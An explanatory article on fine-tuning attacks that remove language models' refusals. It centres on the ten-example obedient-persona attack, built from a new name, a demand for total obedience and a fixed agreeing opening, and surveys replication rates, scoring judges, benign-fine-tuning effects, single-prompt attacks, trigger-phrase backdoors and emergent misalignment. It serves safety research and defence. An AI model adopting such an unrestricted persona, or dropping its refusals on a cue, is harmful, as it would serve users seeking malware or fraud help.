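# Fine-tuning attacks that train language models into obedient or unrestricted personas

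## What are personas, refusal training and fine-tuning attacks?

A fine-tuning attack removes a language model's refusals by training the model a little further. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. Their developers train them to decline requests for things like malware or threats, but anyone who can continue the training can also undo this refusal training. In one version of the attack, harmless extra examples give the model a new name and an obedient character, and the model then answers requests it used to refuse.

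### Where the default assistant comes from

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Developers set them in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. Predicting a story well requires some understanding of its characters, because what they do next depends on what they know and want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the characters a model can produce this way personas. After pretraining alone, a model will continue a president's speech in the president's voice and a forum argument in the voices of the people arguing.

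Making such a model act as an assistant takes a further step. In 2021 one research group did this with text alone. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made another helpful answer the most likely continuation. Developers now add a second training phase, post-training, which changes the model's weights until it writes the assistant's side of a dialogue helpfully and accurately without those examples. The assistant that users talk to is therefore also a persona, which post-training has made the default. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines a character already available from pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

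Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers train the model on written examples of good answers, including refusals (instruction tuning), and they have people judge its answers and then train it towards the ones people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A provider may also run separate filters around the model, but refusal training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced the obedient-persona attack in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They pointed out that refusal training restrains a model whose weights stay fixed and was never meant to keep working after a customer retrains them.

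### What fine-tuning optimises

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Each example has a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user message $u$ and the answer $a$ that the trainer wants. With $m$ examples and starting weights $\theta$, the procedure looks for a change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

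Here $p$ is the probability that the changed model assigns to the wanted answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the product is 0.02 and the penalty, its negative logarithm, is about 3.9. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the product rises to 0.648 and the penalty falls to about 0.43.

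Training lowers the penalty through repeated gradient steps. In each step, software takes a handful of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the penalty (the gradient), and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so 1,000 examples taken 50 at a time make 20 steps per epoch.

The sum covers only the new examples, so nothing in it penalizes a step that improves the fit but weakens the refusals the developer trained in earlier. A trainer who wants to preserve those refusals has to add something that does, such as extra examples of declining.

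Retraining every weight of a large model needs a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round this. Most weights sit in large matrices that turn one list of numbers, $x$, into another, $y$. LoRA freezes such a matrix, $\theta_0$, and trains two thin ones beside it, which *BaLoRA* (2026) writes as

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

If $\theta_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then $\theta_A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\theta_B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than $k$ or $d$. $\theta_B$ usually starts at zero, so the addition doesn't change the model until training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an $r$ of 8, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers and keeps the original 16.8 million fixed, a ratio of 1 to 256. After training, the product of the two thin matrices can be added to the original matrix, so the model runs as fast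 as before.

*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that for GPT-3 it trains up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and needs a third of the memory. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues found in 2025 that a well-configured LoRA can match the quality of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Microsoft uses LoRA in its fine-tuning service. Attackers benefit from these savings as much as other users do.

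### Asking for a character, or training one in

A user can give a chat model a persona just by asking for one, without any training. Most chat models will answer as a grumpy lighthouse keeper if told to, and their weights do not change. The persona lasts as long as the instruction remains in the conversation, and the next conversation starts with the default assistant. A business that wants the same persona every time can describe it in the system prompt, but it has to send that text with every conversation.

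Fine-tuning stores the persona in the model's weights, so it persists across conversations and needs less prompting to bring out. It can also work when an instruction alone does not. When Qi and colleagues only instructed the original models to be absolutely obedient, the instruction failed to unlock them and often triggered refusals. After fine-tuning on ten examples of the obedient persona, the same models complied with most harmful requests. Both tests included the instruction, so the difference comes from the training.

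### Who controls what

An attacker can change a model's weights in two ways. One is through a fine-tuning API, a service in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains its model on them without sharing the weights. The other is to retrain a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

| | Fine-tuning API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The customer writes them; the provider can screen them | The downloader chooses them; nobody screens them |
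| Training procedure | The provider runs it; the customer sets a few options | The downloader decides everything |
| Finished weights | The provider keeps them and lets the customer query the model | The downloader has them |
| Changes without training | None | Direct edits to weights and internal activations |
| The provider's chance to step in | Before, during and after training, and while the model is in use | Before release only |

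Customers who fine-tune a model through an API control few training settings. In 2023 OpenAI let Qi and colleagues set only the number of epochs. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the epochs, the size of the adapter (the small trainable part) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples. The provider can also inspect the finished model. The same guide describes a test in 13 categories of harm, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers in a category fail.

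OpenAI is closing that service. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, those without recent use lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

Someone who downloads open weights may not need training examples to remove a model's refusals. Abliteration, for instance, removes them by editing out a direction in the model's internal activations that largely controls refusal. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench*, a test suite for safeguards against this kind of tampering, that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on someone having central control of the process. No one has that control once the weights are public, so the only remaining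 defences are those the developer built in before release.

Some services fall in between. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker, which lets customers write their own training loop for open-weight models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters while the company supplies the hardware. Such a host could refuse a suspicious job, but the customer could then take the same weights to other hardware, with some added expense and effort.

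### Four kinds of training that weaken refusals

Suppose a library's chat assistant has a single rule, which is never to give away the ending of a detective novel. Fine-tuning it on any one of four quite different datasets might make it break that rule.

The simplest dataset pairs readers' questions about who committed the murder with answers that name the culprit. In a harmful-example attack like this, the trainer demonstrates the forbidden behaviour and relies on it spreading to requests outside the dataset. It did spread when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on actual harmful instructions.

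An identity-shifting attack instead uses examples that never mention an ending. The assistant in them might introduce itself as a butler who carries out every order, and then recommend a cookbook. The model learns a new self-description and a habit of compliance from these examples, and the harm appears only when somebody asks for it. If a reader later asks the butler who the murderer is, the model may well tell them.

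An attack can also work less directly, by training a bad character trait into the model. For example, the training data might show a library assistant deliberately sending readers to the wrong shelf, without giving it a new name or mentioning obedience. Marks and colleagues discuss a real case from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests and found that it expressed a wish to harm humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad data. Such a model may stop refusing harmful requests, but it may also mislead someone who only wants a cookbook, whereas an obedient model is dangerous when its user has bad intentions.

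The last dataset contains notices about opening hours, each paired with a summary. It isn't meant to cause harm, but training on it may still make the assistant more willing to spoil a plot. Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning of this sort weakened refusals in both models they tested, though less than the deliberate attacks did. They suggested that new training may partly overwrite old training (catastrophic forgetting), or that training to be helpful may conflict with training to refuse. They also warned that an attacker could search for the innocent data that do the most damage.

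A provider that screens uploads for harmful text could flag the murder answers, but not the cookbook recommendations or the opening hours. It would notice the wrong directions only if it knew where the shelves were.

### How researchers score the damage

Qi and colleagues assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 received the policy, the request, the model's answer and a rating guide, and scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answer scores 5. This rate and the average score can give different impressions. After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose from 1.29 to 2.47, still in the lower half of the scale, while its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Those figures are out of date because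 they describe a model from 2023, but the measure is still in use.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built theirs around a different worry, that an answer can comply and still be useless. Their judge, again a language model, decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it out, the score is

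$$(1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that isn't a refusal but has the lowest rating for both specificity and conviction. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores 5/8, or 0.625.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals, can also make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 of them on Dolphin, a model whose makers had already trained it not to refuse, so any drop in score had to come from poorer answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores, as well as GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

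Judges that mainly check for compliance miss this. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48, and the GPT-4 judge from Qi and colleagues' work overstated it by 0.21. StrongREJECT was off by 0.01 on average. Most of those answers came from jailbreak prompts, some of which garble the request, so subtracting 0.21 from a fine-tuning result would not reliably correct it. The comparison still suggests that the 2023 rates overstate the attacks' success.

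The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than any other factor. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three open-weight models. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when judged by keyword matching, but on only 2.7% when judged by StrongREJECT's criteria. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

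Heavy fine-tuning can wreck a model's abilities along with its refusals. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that without this limit, some models score as harmful even though they may no longer be able to give much practical help. They also found that increases in StrongREJECT scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with increases on another safety test, drawn from Qi and colleagues' policy-based requests, so it is unwise to compare a harmfulness rate from one paper with a StrongREJECT score from another.

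Even before fine-tuning, the model refuses less reliably than a rate of 0% suggests. Qi and colleagues turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words and took one answer per request. Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary randomness and gave Llama 2, a model from the same family, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, in its original wording and with no jailbreak or retraining. Llama 2 gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, by StrongREJECT's criteria.

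## What did the obedient-agent experiment do and find?

In October 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ten harmless examples of an assistant that has a new name and obeys every instruction. After the training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 87.3% of 330 harmful requests, up from none, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat fulfilled as many as 72.1%, also up from none. Both models are now obsolete, but researchers still use these ten examples, or variations on them, to test newer models and defences.

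### Where the idea came from

Providers can screen uploads for harmful text, so Qi and colleagues expected attackers to turn to data that contained nothing overtly harmful. They built such a dataset to test whether the attack would still work, drawing on two kinds of jailbreak prompt already in circulation.

By 2023, ChatGPT users were sharing role-play prompts that told the model to answer as DAN, a character supposedly free of its usual rules.

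The other was the forced affirmative opening. Chat models usually refuse in their first few words, and each token they write depends on the ones before it, so an answer that begins by agreeing tends to go on to comply. An attacker could therefore make a model much more compliant by changing only its opening sentence. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98 times out of 100 and goes on to help in 90% of the other cases. It then helps with 1.8% of requests. If training makes it open with agreement every time and changes nothing else, it helps with 90%. Real models are messier than this, since they can agree and then back out.

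### The ten examples and the test

Qi and colleagues put both tricks in the training data instead of the prompt. All ten training examples begin with the same system prompt, which gives the model its new name and tells it to obey the user completely. In half of them, the user asks the assistant about itself, and it restates its new identity and promises obedience. In the other half, the user sets an ordinary, harmless task, and the assistant carries it out after a fixed sentence of agreement in its new name. The automated checks of the time flagged none of the examples.

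The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and fine-tuned all of Llama 2's weights, varying the number of epochs. They then gave each model the 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5.

Qi and colleagues took many of the test requests from existing collections of attack prompts and wrote others with the help of language models. They left out some uses that OpenAI's policy prohibits, such as tailored legal advice and medical diagnosis, because the original models already mostly complied with those requests. Including them would have raised the starting harmfulness rates. The remaining requests vary widely in seriousness, but a request for malware counts the same as one for tailored financial advice. The harmfulness rate therefore measures how often a model breaks the policy and gives little indication of how much damage its answers could do.

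| Model | Epochs | Average score | Harmfulness rate | Requests out of 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| | 3 | 1.32 | 7.3% | 24 |
| | 5 | 3.08 | 49.1% | 162 |
| | 10 | 4.67 | 87.3% | 288 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | none | 1.02 | 0% | 0 |
| | 3 | 3.84 | 54.2% | 179 |
| | 5 | 4.27 | 72.1% | 238 |
| | 10 | 4.15 | 68.2% | 225 |

(The original table prints the change in GPT-3.5's average score after ten epochs as +4.67. That is the final score, and the rise from 1.00 is 3.67.)

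After three epochs, GPT-3.5 mostly either refused outright or complied in full, while Llama 2 often did something in between. GPT-3.5 fulfilled 24 requests, and for its overall average to be 1.32, its other 306 answers must have averaged about 1.03, so nearly all of them were plain refusals. Llama 2's 151 remaining answers averaged about 2.5, which means that many of them were partial or vague answers that the judge didn't score as full compliance.

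Llama 2 also fulfilled 13 fewer requests after ten epochs than after five. Qi and colleagues saw a similar decline in their benign fine-tuning runs and suspected that too much training on a dataset also lowers the quality of harmful answers. But they report only one run for each number of epochs, so a difference of 13 requests could easily be due to chance.

### How solid are the rates?

Because GPT-4 gave the scores, Qi and colleagues checked them against human judgement. Four of them scored answers from original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, and they compared 400 of these scores with GPT-4's. Agreement on the exact score had a Cohen's kappa of 0.539, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.792 when they reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful. However, they divided the scores at 3, while the harmfulness rate counts only 5s, so the higher kappa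 doesn't directly validate the rate. The human raters were also not fully independent of GPT-4, because they had used its explanations to settle some of their earlier disagreements with one another.

A much cruder method gave almost the same results. Qi and colleagues searched GPT-3.5's answers for stock refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as harmful. By this measure, 10.6%, 46.7% and 83.9% of answers were harmful after three, five and ten epochs. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the same measure rose from 0% for both models before fine-tuning to 86.9% for GPT-3.5 and 93.9% for Llama 2. There is little doubt, then, that the models stopped refusing. It is less certain how useful their answers were, since both methods tend to overstate harm.

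The attack also made GPT-3.5 worse at ordinary tasks, though still usable. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.62 after ten epochs of fine-tuning on the persona. Qi and colleagues compare this with Llama-2-13b-chat's score of 6.65.

The fine-tuning method also made a large difference. With LoRA, Llama 2's harmfulness rate reached 67.3%, close to the 72.1% from full fine-tuning. With LLaMA-Adapter, another method that trains only a small add-on, it reached 13.9%. With prefix tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a short artificial input placed before the text, it stayed at 0%. The identity-shifting attack barely worked with the last two methods, even though Qi and colleagues had searched for the best settings for each method. Their conclusion that all of these methods suffer from similar problems holds mainly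 for their other datasets.

### Was the prompt doing the work?

Before training, the persona prompt alone did not get either model to fulfill a single request, even with the same system prompt and wording around each request as in the tests after training. GPT-3.5's answers averaged 1.00, the lowest possible score. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which used the ten examples to study how models lose and recover refusals, also reported a starting rate of 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

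The demand for total obedience may have made GPT-3.5 refuse more. Before fine-tuning, the model fulfilled 1.8% of the requests under the milder system prompt that Qi and colleagues used for their harmful-example runs, and 5.5% under the standard prompt for the Alpaca dataset. They suggest OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to resist role-play jailbreaks.

The control does not show which part of the training caused the difference. The examples combine a new name, a promise to obey, a fixed opening sentence and several tasks done without complaint, and no run leaves one of these out.

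### Is it really the identity?

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, examined the dataset and came to doubt that the new identity mattered much. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the ten examples in their original order and tested it on part of AdvBench. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as successful attacks. The success rate was 78%, but it fell to as low as 8% when they shuffled the same ten examples and trained again. Shuffling keeps every statement about the assistant's identity, so if those statements explained the effect, the order shouldn't matter this much.

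Xie and colleagues noticed that the answers about identity, which come first in the original order, are nearly identical. When they rewrote these answers with more varied sentences, the success rate dropped sharply. It also dropped when they replaced the identity examples with ordinary tasks, and it rose when they made the answers more alike. They concluded that repeating similar answers at the start of training may cause the effect that Qi and colleagues had attributed to a change of identity.

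This is the most serious challenge to the original explanation, but it doesn't refute it. Replacing the identity examples with tasks removes both the identity statements and the repetition, so both explanations predict the drop. Order can also matter regardless of what the examples contain, because later gradient steps can partly undo earlier ones when each step uses only some of the examples. Shuffling has no effect when every step averages over all ten, so the shuffling result may not hold for every version of the attack.

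The effect of shuffling varied even within Xie and colleagues' work. In a later comparison that used a shuffled version throughout, Llama-2-7b complied with 50% of the full AdvBench set, compared with 8% in their worst case.

### A new character or a learned cue?

A more basic limit of Qi and colleagues' test is that they made every harmful request inside the persona framing used in training, with the same system prompt and form of address. This isolates the effect of the training, but the rates they measured apply only to the model under that prompt.

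This is a real concern because all ten training examples carry the persona prompt, and none shows the model how to answer under any other. The model may have become generally obedient, or it may equally have learned to comply only when that prompt is present and still refuse as before without it. Either would produce the 87.3% result.

Fine-tuning can create a cue of this kind. In a separate run, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to comply only when a request contained a trigger phrase, and it fulfilled 63.3% of harmful requests with the phrase and 4.2% without it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They ran eight fine-tuning attacks, including the obedient agent, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Taken together, the attacked models looked fairly safe when asked harmful questions directly, but not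 when the questions came in the form each attack had used in training, which for the obedient agent means with its system prompt. Because this result pools very different attacks, some of which rely on secret codes, it doesn't settle how much the obedient persona depends on its prompt.

The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, since anyone who uploads the examples can also type the prompt. But someone who tests the finished model without the prompt may see ordinary refusals and conclude that nothing is wrong.

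### Repeats on newer models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the attack to test a defence or benchmark another attack. Their runs without a defence show how newer models respond, though each paper uses its own version of the examples and its own judge. They report a success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the judge counts as answered.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Safety at One Shot*. They used 100 examples instead of ten, all ordinary tasks from the Alpaca dataset in the obedient persona's voice. The rate rose from 1.5% to 84.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.6% to 81.8% for Mistral 7B, and from 12.1% to 90.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. The assistant doesn't answer questions about itself in any of these examples, so a persona prompt and an obedient opening seem to be enough when there are plenty of examples. Xie and colleagues, by comparison, found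 that ten tasks alone did poorly on Llama 2.

In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used ten examples, again ordinary tasks with the persona added. They took five answers to each of 300 requests from Qi and colleagues' collection and had GPT-5-mini judge them. The attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 23.7% with full fine-tuning and 64.0% with LoRA. Qi and colleagues had found nearly equal results for the two methods, so neither is consistently more dangerous.

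| Model | Version of the attack | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 examples | 84.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 examples, full fine-tuning | 23.7% | Yoon and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 examples, LoRA | 64.0% | Yoon and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 100 examples | 81.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 examples | 90.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
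| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 examples, shuffled | 50.4% | Xie and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 examples, shuffled | 48.1% | Xie and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 10 examples, shuffled | 11.2% | Xie and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 examples, shuffled | 16.2% | Xie and colleagues |

The three success rates for Llama 3.1 8B range from 23.7% to 84.5%, so the rate depends on much more than the model. The papers differ in the number of examples, the training method and the judge. The rates from Xie and colleagues probably understate the attack's effectiveness, because they used the shuffled version, which they had found to be weaker.

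Chance also affects the results. *LoX* (2025), a paper about a defence, reports three runs of the attack on each model without the defence. The success rates were 85%, 78% and 90% on Llama-2-7B, and 68%, 0% and 42% on Mistral-7B-v0.3. The second Mistral run alone would have suggested that the attack doesn't work, so single runs, including Qi and colleagues' own, deserve some caution.

Yoon and colleagues also tried the attack on the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that OpenAI offered in April 2026. It succeeded less often than a rival attack, which had success rates of 59.1% on GPT-4o and 70.2% on GPT-4.1.

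Fine-tuning sometimes severely reduced the models' abilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.3% to 8.0% and GPT-4.1's from 23.7% to 14.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o did almost as well as before, but the small GPT-4.1-nano fell from 82.5% to 1.7%. That drop might be partly due to answers in a form that the test can't mark. Even so, the obedient persona might have been less useful to an attacker who wanted expert help.

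Most of these models date from 2024, so their results are dated too. The newest ones with exact published rates are GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B, both from 2025. There appear to be no published results for this attack on current frontier models. Outside researchers can run it only on models with open weights or models that a provider offers for fine-tuning, so the lack of results is not evidence that the newest models would resist it.

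## How few training examples are enough?

Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most refusals from the two models that Qi and colleagues tested in 2023, and in 2026 a team at Microsoft undid the safety training of 15 newer models by training each on a single prompt. These counts are easy to misread because the effect of a training run also depends on how many times the model goes through the examples and how far each gradient step moves the weights, and most papers change several of these at once.

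### Ten, fifty and a hundred harmful examples

Besides the obedient-persona attack, Qi and colleagues ran one that used harmful examples. They took 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with matching answers from a collection Anthropic had published for safety research. They checked by hand that each one was harmful and made sure none overlapped with their 330 test requests. They then trained each model for five passes through its set.

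| Harmful examples | Gradient steps (Llama 2) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 25 | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 80.0% | 91.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 10 examples weakened its safety about as much as fine-tuning it on 100, and cost less than $0.20 in fees. Llama 2's harmfulness rate rose between 10 and 50 examples, then leveled off. Few later papers vary the number of examples this directly.

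For Llama 2, each step in the table used a batch of ten examples, so five epochs took five steps with ten examples and 25 steps with 50. The run with 50 examples had five times as much data and five times as many steps as the run with ten, so it is unclear from the table which of the two raised the rate. The number of steps for GPT-3.5 is unknown because OpenAI controlled the batches.

In a follow-up study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 100 harmful examples and tested it during training. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Much longer training on the same examples raised it only to 88.9%. This fits an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that the number of epochs made little difference with 100 harmful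 examples.

The number of distinct examples probably matters too. Five training steps on ten examples gave 50.0% in 2023, while four to six steps on the larger set gave between 76.4% and 87.9% in 2024. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also used different step sizes and sampled answers differently.

With the ten persona examples, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 7.3% after three epochs to 87.3% after ten. On Llama 2, oddly, the persona examples, though harmless, worked faster than the harmful ones. After five steps, ten persona examples gave a rate of 72.1%, while ten harmful examples gave 50.0%. One possible reason is that half the persona answers open with the same sentence of agreement, which a model can learn in very few steps. But the two tests also used different system prompts, and the persona's prompt demanded total obedience.

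### What ordinary fine-tuning does by accident

Any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so an attack needs to do more damage than fine-tuning without harmful intent. Qi and colleagues measured this baseline with a single pass through public datasets. Training on Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. Llama 2's rate also rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of conversations about images.

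In every benign fine-tuning run, the models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original refusal training may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining text may have been unbalanced.

The identity-shifting attack on Llama 2 looks very efficient against this baseline. One pass through Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples takes about 400 gradient steps and left the model with a harmfulness rate of 16.1%, while three steps on the ten persona examples raised it to 54.2%. On GPT-3.5, the attack's rate after three epochs was 7.3%, well below the rate Alpaca had produced unintentionally, and it exceeded Alpaca's only in the five-epoch run, at 49.1%.

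The size of the updates also matters in benign fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca with larger steps and smaller batches, the model generally refused fewer harmful requests, possibly because the updates were bigger and less stable. Training for more epochs did not reliably reduce refusals further.

Most of the harm from benign data also seems to come early. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on two ordinary tasks, writing database queries and summarising dialogues, for more than 600 steps each. The resulting models fulfilled 14.9% and 25.5% of harmful requests, respectively, but had already reached 13.6% and 22.1% after the first ten steps. They suspect the cause is how answers begin. Chat models learn to open helpful answers with a pleasantry, but the task data go straight to the answer, so the first steps make large corrections to the model's opening words.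 These corrections may also disturb its refusals.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models, though these date from 2024. They fine-tuned each model on three benign tasks (database queries, dialogue summaries and school mathematics), on 100 persona examples and on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Before | Benign tasks | 100 persona examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
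| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 7.6% to 30.9% | 84.5% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 29.4% to 45.2% | 81.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 14.5% to 33.9% | 90.3% | 98.8% |

On every model, the persona examples produced rates at least 36 percentage points higher than the most damaging benign task, and the rates for the harmful examples were somewhat higher still. Using 500 or 1,000 harmful examples brought the rates close to 100%, a small gain over the first hundred. Benign training also weakened refusals in GPT-4.1, released in 2025, whose rate rose from 0% to 12.4% after fine-tuning on database queries.

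### Is ten a real threshold?

These experiments don't show that ten is the smallest number that works. Qi and colleagues did not report runs with fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues wanted to train GPT-4.1 on a single example but had to use ten because that was OpenAI's minimum.

Later studies of the obedient persona often use about 100 examples, sometimes for purely practical reasons. Qi, Panda and colleagues wrote more examples by hand, in the same format, because the original ten did not fill one of their batches. With 100 examples and 25 epochs, the attack succeeded on 79.5% of requests for Llama 2 and 83.6% for Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, averaged over three runs. Counting repeats, each model was trained on 2,500 examples. In the five-epoch run from 2023, Llama 2 was trained on 50, and the attack succeeded on 72.1% of requests. If the two tests are comparable, 50 times as much training raised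 the success rate for Llama 2 by about seven percentage points.

Ten examples seem less reliable on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where Yoon and colleagues' ten-example runs had clearly lower success rates than Zhang and colleagues' run with a hundred. The order of a small set can also matter, as Xie and colleagues found when they shuffled the ten examples. It did not matter in Qi and colleagues' own Llama 2 runs, because every training step used all ten.

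Some examples also do more harm than others, so their number alone is an incomplete measure. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to find the examples in a dataset that push a model towards unsafe behaviour, so that a trainer can remove them before training. The method compares the gradient from each training example with the gradient from harmful answers. The researchers first tested it on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. In the best case, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time, even though the two sets were very similar. A small part of a large dataset may therefore cause most of the damage.

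### One prompt, fifteen models

The smallest published dataset contains one prompt and no example answer. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used it on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek (distilled versions), Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The prompt was a fairly mild harmful request that mentioned no violence, crime or sexual content. It gave the model no new identity, so this was not an identity-shifting attack.

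The most detailed results are for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from 2025. On Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harmful request, the share of requests it fulfilled rose from 13% to 93% after fine-tuning. The share also rose in categories very different from the training prompt. On three other tests, it rose from about zero to over 90%.

The model trained on a single harmful prompt reached only 46% on StrongREJECT, a test designed to discount answers that comply but are useless. Training on a full set of harmful prompts raised that to 61%. The two versions scored almost the same on Sorry-Bench, so the single prompt apparently removed refusals about as well as the full set did.

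The models mostly kept their abilities. Russinovich and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its original performance that the model kept on six ordinary tests. On average, this combined score was 79% for the single prompt, 81% for the full set and 69% for abliteration. Some losses don't show in the averages. GPT-OSS-20B's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.59, while its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics rose slightly.

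Although the training used only one prompt, the models were updated repeatedly based on feedback on their own answers. They therefore received much more information than the prompt contained, so the figure is hard to compare with ten written examples. It does show that counting or screening examples is a poor guide to how much a training run can change a model. In its summary, Microsoft cautions that refusal training still reduces harmful answers in many real deployments, and it advises anyone who fine-tunes a model to test its safety afterwards.

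### Why so little is enough

The usual explanation is that the model can already write the harmful answer, and fine-tuning only changes whether it does. It learned a good deal about malware and fraud in pretraining. Declining to use that knowledge is much simpler to learn and to undo.

The ten examples in the identity-shifting attack cover self-introductions and everyday tasks. They contain no information about malware, so anything the model later writes about malware must draw on what it knew before fine-tuning. Harmful examples might also teach the model something new, which makes it less clear where its later answers come from.

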